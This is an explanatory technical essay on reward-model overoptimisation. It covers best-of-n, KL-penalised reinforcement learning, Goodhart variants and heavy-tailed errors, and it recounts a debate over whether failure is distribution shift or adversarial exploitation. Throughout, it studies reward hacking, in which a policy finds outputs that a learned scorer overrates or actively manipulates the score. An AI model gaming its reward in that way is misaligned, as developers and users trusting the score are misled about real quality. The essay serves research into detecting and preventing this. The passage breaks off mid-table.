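# Is Optimisation Pressure on a Learned Objective a Robustness Problem? Distribution Shift, Adversarial Exploitation and the Alternatives

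## Learned objectives, optimisers and the question in dispute

A learned objective is a machine-learning model that scores outputs in place of human judges. Developers use one when they want an AI system to produce good answers or plans, for example, but they cannot write a formula for "good" and it is impractical to have a person judge every attempt. They collect a limited number of human judgements, train a model to predict them, and then steer the AI system towards outputs that the model scores highly. The most familiar examples are the reward models that companies use to train chatbots.

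Such a model stands in for the true objective, which is whatever the designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The model never matches that objective perfectly, and for many purposes it doesn't need to. But it can be right about almost all of an AI system's ordinary outputs and badly wrong about a few strange ones. If some of those strange outputs score highest, a process that selects for high scores will pick them.

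Few researchers doubt that this happens, but they disagree about what kind of failure it is. It might be distribution shift, where a model receives inputs unlike those it learned from. It might be adversarial exploitation, similar to a spammer searching for messages that a filter misclassifies. The mistake might be maximising a learned score at all, or the score might have measured the wrong thing from the beginning, in which case making the model more robust would not help. The diagnosis determines which repair is worth trying.

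### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Annotators compare answers because people find it hard to keep to the same scale when marking a hundred answers out of ten. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that picking the better of two answers is easier and often more reliable.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. Someone asked two models whether they knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label records only that choice, not the reason for it. GPT-4's answer names a different man, but it is also longer and more cautious,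 and a single pair of answers can't show which of these properties the annotator preferred. Many pairs can, but only if the properties vary independently in the data.

Training turns a pile of such choices into a score $r(x, y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives the probability that a person prefers one answer to another:

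$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point means winning about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula, which amounts to logistic regression on differences in score. Engineers usually start with a pretrained language model and replace the output layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number.

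The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no predicted preference, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats a reward model as a proxy rather than a measuring device. It judges the model by its accuracy on comparisons held out of training, its calibration (whether answers given a 73% chance of winning win 73% of the time) and the behaviour of the systems that developers build with it. The accuracy and calibration checks normally use the same sort of outputs that the annotators compared, so excellent results on them do not show how the reward model performs on other kinds of output.

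### Three ways to raise the score

Once developers have a score, they need a procedure that raises it. The system being optimised is the policy, a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the procedure selects for a high score.

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. It draws n outputs, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one, so a larger n applies more optimisation pressure. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes it as a lightweight alternative or complement to reinforcement learning, with competitive results. The policy could have produced the selected output without this procedure, but a large n makes rare outputs more likely to be among those drawn. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) offers the intuition that outputs which are unlikely under the policy are more prone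 to reward hacking, in which an output scores highly without having the quality that the score is meant to measure.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

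The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the new distribution of outputs has moved from the old one, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty per nat. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, a policy may drift away from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving.

For a fixed prompt the problem has an exact solution, which Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives by setting the derivative with respect to each output's probability to zero:

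$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\lambda}$$

Each output's new probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by an exponential function of its score. When $\lambda$ is large, the policy stays close to its starting distribution. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring output.

Direct search over inputs drops the starting policy altogether. It begins from something arbitrary, such as an image of random noise, and repeatedly nudges it in the direction that raises the score $f$ (here $\eta$ is the step size):

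$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

This uses the same gradient-based method that trains neural networks, except that, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains, the network's parameters stay frozen while the input changes. Nothing keeps the result close to realistic inputs. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applied the method to directions inside an image network that represent concepts such as "boat" or "horse". The naive form, which only maximises similarity to the concept, often produces fine-grained artefacts like those in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err.

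### Reliable on what, and under how much pressure?

A scorer is reliable on its training distribution if its scores mostly agree with true quality on outputs drawn from the source that supplied the comparisons. It is reliable under optimisation if true quality also rises when an optimiser pushes the score higher. This depends on the optimiser and the amount of pressure as well as on the scorer, so the same reward model might be reliable under best-of-4 sampling and unreliable under best-of-1,000. The most demanding standard is worst-case reliability, which requires the scorer to be right on every input that a search could reach.

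*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines the failure. The definition applies to methods with a parameter, such as n in best-of-n, that raises both the expected learned score and the KL divergence when increased. Reward hacking occurs if there is a threshold beyond which expected true quality is lower than at the threshold, even though the learned score keeps rising. The stage past the threshold is also called overoptimisation.

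Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, gives an example small enough to check by hand. It has one prompt and three possible outputs. The learned score is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, perhaps a confident tone, that the preference data happened to reward.

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
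| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before optimisation, the average true quality is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. The learned score looks very good on this distribution. Its correlation with true quality is about 0.88, and it correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different outputs, since nearly all such pairs compare A with B. It errs only on pairs that include C, which makes up 2% of draws. But C has the highest learned score, 0.64 compared with 0.62 for the next highest, so maximising the learned score selects an output with a true quality of 0.4, which is worse than A or B.

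What happens on the way there is also instructive. Best-of-n on these numbers gives the following averages:

| n | Learned score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 19 | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Selecting from a few draws helps because its main effect is to choose A over B. Past n = 4, the growing chance that C is among the draws outweighs that benefit, and by n = 19 the gain has gone. The learned score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

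The KL-penalised policy follows a similar curve for a slightly different reason. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so C's lead of 0.02 has the same effect as a much larger one. In the exponential formula the size of the lead matters, and a small lead makes up for C's rarity only when $\lambda$ is tiny. True quality peaks at about 0.86 with $\lambda$ near 0.035, and falls below its starting value once $\lambda$ drops under roughly 0.008. A policy that always chooses C has a KL divergence of $\ln 50$, or about 3.9 nats, from the starting policy.

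Gans constructed the example and chose its numbers to create the trap. It shows that a learned objective can be highly accurate on typical outputs and still have a bad maximum, but not how often real reward models contain an output like C or how much optimisation it takes to reach one.

### Faces, and the image that scores highest

An online argument from 2022 is a convenient place to start on the dispute over what to call this failure. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022), who writes for the research group AI Impacts, collected what she saw as gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably be catastrophic. She challenged, among other things, the claim that human value is fragile, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk. He argued that if a description of what people want leaves out one component, such as boredom, the future that best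 fits the description might be a single perfect moment repeated endlessly.

Grace replied that human faces are fragile in this sense too, since a face without a nose no longer looks typical, but that machine-learning systems that imitate faces don't leave out the nose. She pointed to a website of computer-generated portraits, almost none of which has blatant anatomical errors. An adult writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. A system that learns from a great many examples makes different, usually smaller errors.

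Grace wrote *d* for the gap between human values and the values of an AI system trained to share them. She knew of two things that would widen it. A finite set of examples leaves the fit imperfect, and training might accidentally produce a system that only pretends to have the intended values. If developers avoid the second problem, she thought, *d* could well be very small, and more data would shrink it further. She also thought an AI that learned her values as well as AI learns faces might plausibly carry them out better than she does. She left open how small *d* has to be.

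Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, answered, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Asked what he meant, he granted that AI systems can work out what a face is, but argued that if you ask one for the most face-like thing possible, you don't get something very like a human face.

One participant in the discussion under Grace's post found the request confused, and "the most face-like image" can indeed mean several things. A face generator produces samples by turning random noise into images, and it works well if those images follow the same distribution as photographs of faces. One can also ask the generator for its most probable image. The participant approximated this with StyleGAN2-ADA by setting all of its random inputs to zero, the peak of their bell curve, and got an ordinary face. Someone else objected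 that the densest point among the random inputs need not be the densest point among the images. Or one can search for the image that a classifier scores highest for faceness. Soares presumably had this in mind, and the participant asked why it should matter, given that nobody uses face models that way.

Another commenter replied that someone who wants a really good essay does not want the most probable essay in the human distribution, which would probably be a single word or, after a correction for length, the same word repeated to the end. They want the essay that scores highest on their measure of quality, so they need a measure that is still accurate for the highest-scoring essays. Gans's example with three outputs shows the same distinction, since sampling gives A or B 98 times in 100 and maximising gives C.

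What a high-scoring image looks like depends on how one searches for it. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, tested this with CLIP, a family of models that represent images and text as vectors in a shared space, where the similarity of two vectors measures how well an image fits a caption. CLIP models can't generate images themselves. When Fort and Whitaker optimised pixels directly for high similarity, they got noise-like patterns. They then built the image as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1×1 to 224×224, optimised all the layers at once, and added random shifts and pixel noise at each step. After 100 steps, this produced recognisable scenes, including an Icelandic volcano erupting and Cambridge on a winter night.

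So the scorer had learned far more about what things look like than the noise suggested. This gives Grace's side some support, but I don't think it answers Soares.

Fort and Whitaker added the layers and random shifts as outside constraints, which steer the search towards natural images. They report that both interpretable pictures and noise can match a given CLIP vector, and that a search on the score alone typically ends in noise.

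One side then compared a function that turns noise into realistic faces with one that takes a predicted future and scores it roughly as a human would. They argued that since machine learning has mastered the first, it can probably master the second. The commenter with the essay example held that the two have little in common. A face generator only has to approximate a distribution, but a function that scores futures exists so that someone can select futures by their score. It therefore has to stay reliable under heavy optimisation pressure, which the commenter thought much harder than being reliable on the training distribution.

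The defender of the analogy questioned what it could mean to "break" an objective, since more optimisation gives outputs that score better on it. The defender thought the most sensible reading was distribution shift. As an AI system plans further ahead, it considers stranger futures, and a scorer that learned from familiar ones stops working well. The known remedy would be to retrain and enlarge the scorer along with the model that proposes the futures. The defender also suggested that a system could plan much as image generators make pictures, with a model of realistic futures keeping the score in check.

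The first commenter replied that "break" had meant reward hacking, which better training of the scorer would not be enough to stop. Even if perfect human labellers replaced the learned scorer, the commenter argued, strong optimisation would still tend to find futures that merely looked good to them. A third participant thought this missed Grace's claim that learned models of faces leave out nothing important, which can be true even if classifiers are easy to fool. It was also not obvious to this participant that safety requires a scorer able to withstand an arbitrarily capable adversary.

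Gans's numbers partly support both readings of "break". Optimisation moves the policy to a region where comparisons were scarce, one output in fifty, and enough comparisons involving C would correct its score, which looks like distribution shift. But C became common because its score was too high, not through drift or bad luck. If the corrected scorer overrates some other rare output, the next round of optimisation will favour that output for the same reason.

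## How selection can turn a small average error into a large one

Grace thought that the gap *d* between an AI system's values and the intended ones could well be very small, and left open how small it has to be. The answer depends on what "small" means. Maximising a learned objective is safe if the objective is nearly right about every possible output, but if it is nearly right only on average, maximising it may be safe or disastrous, depending on where the errors are. The algebra behind this is compatible with both sides of the dispute.

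### Small errors everywhere

Fix a prompt, and write $r(y)$ for the learned score of an output $y$ and $r^*(y)$ for its true quality. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\hat y$ be the output with the highest learned score and $y^*$ the output that is really best. Then

$$r^*(\hat y) \;\ge\; r(\hat y) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; r(y^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; r^*(y^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

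The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because no output has a higher learned score than $\hat y$. So maximising the learned score loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of true quality, however hard the search.

Gans's three outputs come close to this limit. Only differences between scores affect the choice, so we can add 0.02 to all three learned scores. The errors are then −0.26 for A, −0.10 for B and +0.26 for C, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.26 and the largest possible loss is 0.52. Choosing C instead of A loses 0.50.

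If *d* is a limit of this kind, Grace's optimism is justified. When the error is at most 0.01 everywhere, the loss is at most 0.02, and reducing the error reduces the loss. But testing a scorer on random outputs can't establish such a limit. Someone who checks 10,000 outputs and finds no serious error can be 95% confident that serious errors affect fewer than about 3 outputs in 10,000. They still don't know how bad the remaining errors are, or how highly those outputs score.

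### Small errors on average

What training and testing do control is an average. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model by its mean squared error over outputs from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[(r(y) - r^*(y))^2\big]$$

From here on, $\varepsilon$ is the square root of this average, the root-mean-square error. Optimisation replaces $\pi_0$ with a new policy $\pi$, which makes some outputs more common and others rarer. The density ratio $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ records by how much. An output with a density ratio of 50 is fifty times as likely as before, so its error counts fifty times as much in the new average. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound:

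$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|r - r^*| \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[w\,|r - r^*|\big] \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]}$$

For best-of-n, the density ratio can't exceed n. An output must be drawn to be selected, and its chance of appearing in n draws is at most n times its chance of appearing in one.

A sharper result comes from looking at where an output ranks. Suppose its learned score is higher than a fraction $u$ of the starting policy's outputs. It wins if the other $n-1$ draws all score lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$, so its density ratio is $n u^{n-1}$ (assuming no ties). The average of the square of this, over all ranks from 0 to 1, is $n^2/(2n-1)$. The average error after best-of-n is therefore at most

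$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{n}{\sqrt{2n-1}}$$

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the same quantity in another form, as a bound of $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$ on the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared density ratio minus 1. With a root-mean-square error of 0.05, the limits are:

| n | Highest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible average error |
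|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.6 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 8.2 | 3.54 |

If true quality runs from 0 to 1, a limit of 1.12 rules nothing out. For large n, the limit grows roughly in proportion to the square root of n, so a developer who quadruples the number of draws has to halve $\varepsilon$ to keep the same guarantee.

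A real scorer reaches the limit only if its errors are concentrated in exactly the outputs that best-of-n is likely to select. For n = 1,000, its error would have to be about 2.2 at the top of the ranking, half that 0.07% of the way down, and almost zero for the great majority of outputs.

Other optimisers can produce much larger density ratios. Under the exponential formula for the KL-penalised policy, with learned scores from 0 to 1 and a $\lambda$ of 0.1, the ratio can reach $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Direct search over inputs has no starting policy, so this argument puts no limit on it.

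An upper limit might be far above the actual loss, so Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss from best-of-n does grow about as fast as $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. In these cases, the reward model's errors are on outputs that the starting policy rarely produces, which appear among the draws only when n is large. But when n is small, the draws may not include good outputs. Even with the ideal n, the worst-case loss shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, so reducing the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 reduces the loss by a factor of only 100.

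Huang and colleagues prove that for any method that can only sample outputs and score them, there is a case in which the loss is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the average density ratio of the policy that one hopes to match. With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this bound is 0.125. They also give a more cautious selection rule whose loss is within a constant factor of this bound.

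The output that best-of-n selects beats a fresh output from the starting policy on learned score in $n/(n+1)$ of comparisons, however much true quality falls (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, *Privacy Without Regret*, 2026). For n = 1,000, the win rate is 99.9%.

### One flawed output in a thousand

So far the bounds describe the worst case. To see what decides whether it happens, suppose that one in every thousand outputs from the starting policy has a serious flaw, such as an invented citation, and that a developer uses best-of-1,000. There are a great many possible outputs and no two have the same score. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then

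$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n} = \ln 1000 - 0.999 \approx 5.9 \text{ nats}$$

How often the selected output is flawed depends on how the flaw is related to the score:

| Relation between flaw and learned score | Selected outputs with the flaw |
|---|---|
| Flawed outputs always score lowest | practically none |
| The flaw is unrelated to the score | 0.1% |
| Flawed outputs are scattered at random through the top 1% of scores | 10% |
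| Flawed outputs always score highest | 63% |

The last figure, $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, is the chance that a thousand draws include at least one flawed output. When the flaw is unrelated to the score, selecting on the score leaves the flaw rate at one in a thousand.

The policy has moved equally far in all four cases, so the size of the shift can't explain why they differ. They differ because of how the shift is related to the error. When flawed outputs always score highest, the rise in their share accounts for 3.7 of the 5.9 nats. When the flaw is unrelated to the score, it accounts for none of them, and the policy moves only among outputs that are equally likely to be flawed.

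As in Gans's example, the usual tests would barely detect the worst of these scorers. If it ranked everything else correctly, it would still get 99.8% of random pairs right. Its average error can be small too. Suppose flawed outputs have a true quality of 0 and all others 1, and the scorer gives everything about 1, with flawed outputs slightly higher. Its root-mean-square error is 0.032. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound then allows an average error of at most 0.71 after best-of-1,000, and the actual figure is 0.63, so one consistently overrated flaw is enough to bring the error close to the bound.

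Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out the general rule. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of outputs at rank $u$ in the learned score. The average true quality after best-of-n is

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

This curve contains everything about the scorer that matters to best-of-n. As n grows, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ shifts towards the highest percentiles, and at n = 64 about half of it lies above the 99th. Gui and colleagues prove that true quality can fall as n increases only if $Q$ decreases somewhere.

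They also bound how much a hidden defect can change the results. If two scorers have the same curve except in the top fraction $\delta$ of ranks, their results can differ by at most $1 - (1-\delta)^n$ times the range of true quality. For a defect in the top thousandth, the bound is 1% of that range at n = 10, 9.5% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000. A developer who tests best-of-100 and sees steady improvement therefore has little evidence about best-of-10,000. Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of outputs sampled and checked.

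Mroueh shows that the formula for the KL divergence, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, is exact under conditions like those of the example, with infinitely many outputs and no ties, and is otherwise an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) finds that the gap between the formula and the true value grows without limit when n is large compared with the number of outputs that the policy can produce. This happens in Gans's example, where the true KL divergence can never exceed 3.9 nats, its value when the policy always chooses C, while the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000 and keeps rising.

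### An adversary as the worst distribution shift

These results make it easier to see how "distribution shift" and "adversarial exploitation" are related. Researchers on adversarial examples usually define the risk as follows. Draw an ordinary input $x$ from a distribution $P$, let an attacker replace it with any $x'$ from a set $B(x)$ of permitted changes, and record the loss $\ell$ for the most damaging one:

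$$R_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \ell(x')\Big]$$

Now leave out the attacker. Consider every distribution $Q$ that one could make from $P$ by moving each input somewhere within its permitted set. None of them has an average loss above $R_{\text{adv}}$, since no moved input can do more damage than the worst permitted change. One of them matches it exactly, namely the distribution that moves every input to its worst permitted change. So

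$$R_{\text{adv}} = \max_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim Q}[\ell(x')]$$

In other words, adversarial risk is the loss under the worst distribution shift in a given set.

Among all distribution shifts whose density ratios are at most $M$, the worst puts all of its probability on the $1/M$ of outputs with the largest losses. If $M = 1{,}000$ and one output in a thousand is flawed, every output after this shift is flawed. Best-of-1,000 selection returns a flawed output only 63% of the time, because some batches of a thousand draws contain no flawed output to select.

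The learned score is the sum of true quality and error, so an optimiser that selects outputs for a high score selects partly for errors in their favour, even though it doesn't target errors directly. The resulting distribution shift may be close to the worst possible one or far from it.

So a failure can be both adversarial and a case of distribution shift, but the two labels suggest different things about what happens after retraining. If someone trains a photo classifier in summer and uses it in winter, the shift doesn't depend on the classifier's particular mistakes, and retraining on snow won't change the winter photos. An adversary's inputs do depend on the classifier, so retraining changes them.

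### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Researchers often discuss these failures as cases of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The usual wording today is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this can happen, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies them to reward models.

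Regressional failure occurs when the measure is the goal plus some noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Height is imperfectly correlated with ability, so the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. The team does better than it would by drafting at random, but less well than one would predict from the players' heights.

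In extremal failure, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the measure and the goal were related. Suppose that longer answers were always better in the data used to train a reward model. The reward model may then give higher scores to longer answers without limit, and a policy that maximises its score will write answers far longer than any in the data, even though the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues describe out-of-distribution failures of reward models as extremal failures.

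Causal failure can happen at ordinary lengths. Answers that contain more information tend to be longer, so length correlates with quality in the data. But padding an answer makes it longer without adding information, so it doesn't improve quality.

Adversarial failure requires another agent with goals of its own. For reward models, Gao and colleagues take this to mean that the policy actively manipulates the score. They did not expect this in their experiments because they thought the models were too weak.

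These kinds of failure give each view in the dispute some support. Extremal failure is close to what people mean by distribution shift, while causal failure suggests that the score rewards the wrong property. But the kinds aren't exclusive, and the example with one flawed output in a thousand could belong to several of them. The chance of selecting a flawed answer is 63% whether flawed answers score highest because they are extraordinarily long, because they have a feature that usually accompanies quality, or because a policy has learned to produce answers that the scorer overrates.

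*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional kind the easiest to deal with, since one can "just use Bayes", which means discounting a high score by the amount that is probably noise. This corrects the forecast but doesn't necessarily change the choice, because if all outputs are equally noisy, the one with the highest score still has the highest expected value.

### Noise that only wastes effort

Regressional failure has an exact formula in its simplest form. Suppose the learned score is $r = r^* + z$, where true quality $r^*$ and noise $z$ are independent and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that the average true quality of outputs with a learned score of $s$ is

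$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r = s] = \mathbb{E}[r^*] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[r]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality. It is always positive, so true quality never falls as the learned score rises.

If quality and noise both have a variance of 1, on average half of any gain in the learned score is a gain in true quality. Picking the best of 1,000 samples then raises the learned score by about 4.6 points on average and true quality by about 2.3. If the noise variance is instead nine times the quality variance, the learned score rises by about 10.3 points and true quality by 1.0. The developer gets much less improvement than the learned score implies, but the search still helps. When true quality falls under optimisation, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, something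 other than independent Gaussian noise must be responsible.

### Why the tails matter

One candidate is noise in which extreme values are more common. Suppose outputs are either bad (quality 0) or good (quality 1), and the two are equally common. An output with a very high score $s$ is either bad with an error of $s$, or good with a slightly smaller error of $s - 1$. The probability that it is good depends on how much rarer the larger error is.

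With normal noise (standard deviation 1), the larger error is rarer by a factor of $e^{s - 1/2}$. At a score of 5, the odds are 90 to 1 that the output is good, and they improve as the score rises. With Laplace noise of scale 1, whose tails fall off exponentially, the factor is always $e$, so the output has a 73% chance of being good however high it scores. With power-law noise, whose density falls as $1/t^4$, the factor shrinks towards 1 as the score rises. The chance of a good output is 71% at a score of 5 and 51% at a score of 100. A very high score then gives almost no information about whether the output is good, because the larger error is nearly as likely as the smaller one.

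Gui and colleagues prove that this pattern is general when true quality is bounded and the noise is independent of it. As n grows, the true quality of best-of-n outputs approaches the best possible level under Gaussian noise, a plateau under Laplace noise, and the starting policy's average under heavy-tailed noise. In the heavy-tailed case, if some smaller n does better than that average, true quality must rise and then fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that normally distributed errors produce only a very weak Goodhart effect, but that if the errors follow a power law with thicker tails than the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest values of the measure.

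The decline can come late. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with Student-t noise, which has power-law tails, true quality had clearly begun to fall by n = 512 for the four heaviest-tailed versions. For the lightest-tailed version, it was still rising at n = 512, although their theorem implies that it will eventually return to the starting average.

### How a KL penalty can miss a heavy tail

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty in reinforcement learning can fail when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In that case, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average learned score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

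A policy can raise its average learned score by making extremely overrated outputs slightly less rare. If the starting policy's errors exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, it produces errors above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them in 1% of outputs raises the average learned score by about 15 points. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.15 nats, about a quarter of best-of-4's. A policy that instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs also raises the average by about 15 points, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Nearly all of this second policy's outputs are the same as before, so average true quality hardly changes if true quality has light tails.

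The KL divergence misses how much the two policies differ in their density ratios. The average squared density ratio is about 100,000 for the first policy and about 100 million for the second. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, one of a family of measures that give more weight to large density ratios. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average squared density ratio. For a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, though not those with tails as heavy as a power law, the paper proves that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits how far the average learned score can rise.

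Best-of-n has some protection of this kind built in, because it can't raise any output's probability by more than a factor of n. Zhang and colleagues show that if the chance of a score above $t$ falls roughly as $e^{-t^\theta}$, the average learned score grows no faster than $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. This limit applies only to the learned score, so a policy whose score rises slowly can still be getting worse.

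Kwa and colleagues prove that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them, and capping the learned score removes this particular failure. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to interpret. A direct search found some high-scoring token sequences, but a policy could not use them to raise its average score much while keeping the penalty small. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would incur a penalty of more than 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the usual problem with reward models like these. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed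 errors without guaranteeing them.

### Thin tails are not enough

The reassuring results for Gaussian noise also assume that the error is independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate this assumption, and they suggest that this explains the drop in quality Gao and colleagues observed.

A small change to the Gaussian case reverses the result and makes strong selection worse than picking at random. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Correct answers have learned scores with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A correct answer outscores an incorrect one about two times in three, so the scorer is useful for comparing two answers. But above a score of 2, correct and incorrect answers are equally common, and above 4, incorrect answers outnumber correct ones by 17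 to 1. Best-of-500 almost always finds an answer scoring above 4, so it selects an incorrect answer well over 90% of the time, compared with 50% for picking at random.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a competition between the upper tails of the scores for correct and incorrect answers. It confirms that Gaussian scores can produce reward hacking when the scores of incorrect answers vary enough. Gui and colleagues prove a version of this result for quality measured on a continuous scale. If Gaussian errors are larger at some levels of quality than at others, best-of-n converges on the level with the largest errors as n grows, even if that level is worse than a random draw.

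Such a scorer can fail even if it gives bad outputs lower scores on average. The scorer in the example does this, and it fails because its scores for incorrect answers vary more. Unfamiliar kinds of output could plausibly cause the same failure if a reward model was trained on few comparisons involving them and its scores for them are scattered widely in both directions. The low scores do no harm, since best-of-n discards those outputs.

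## The view that the problem is distribution shift

On this view, a reward model fails under optimisation for an ordinary reason. Developers fit it to the starting policy's outputs, but training changes the policy, so the reward model ends up scoring outputs unlike those it was fitted to. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) makes a typical version of this argument. As the policy changes while the reward model stays fixed, the scores become less reliable, and the policy comes to produce long answers, markdown formatting or emojis that raise the score without improving the quality of its answers.

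If the problem is distribution shift, much of the remedy already exists. Statisticians have long studied how to fit a model to data from one source for use on another, and their methods don't involve an attacker. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) applied such methods to reward models in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Others had already blamed overoptimisation on distribution shift, but Ackermann et al. knew of nobody who had tried the standard tools for adapting to it.

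### Why more of the old data does not help

The argument starts from covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label for each input stays the same. For example, an annotator's opinion of two summaries doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. Covariate shift alone need not do lasting harm. If some setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly, training on enough varied comparisons from the old policy will find it, and it will still be right after the policy changes.

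The problem arises when no setting of the model's parameters matches the true objective, which statisticians call misspecification. The fit is then a compromise, and the best compromise depends on which outputs get the most weight.

Suppose that an answer's true quality is $2t - t^2$, where $t$ is its length in standard deviations above the starting average. Quality rises until $t = 1$ and then falls, but the reward model can only learn a straight line. Lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and training raises their average, $\mu$, from 0. At any stage, the least-squares line for the current outputs has a slope of $2 - 2\mu$.

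| Average length $\mu$ | Slope of the best line there | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

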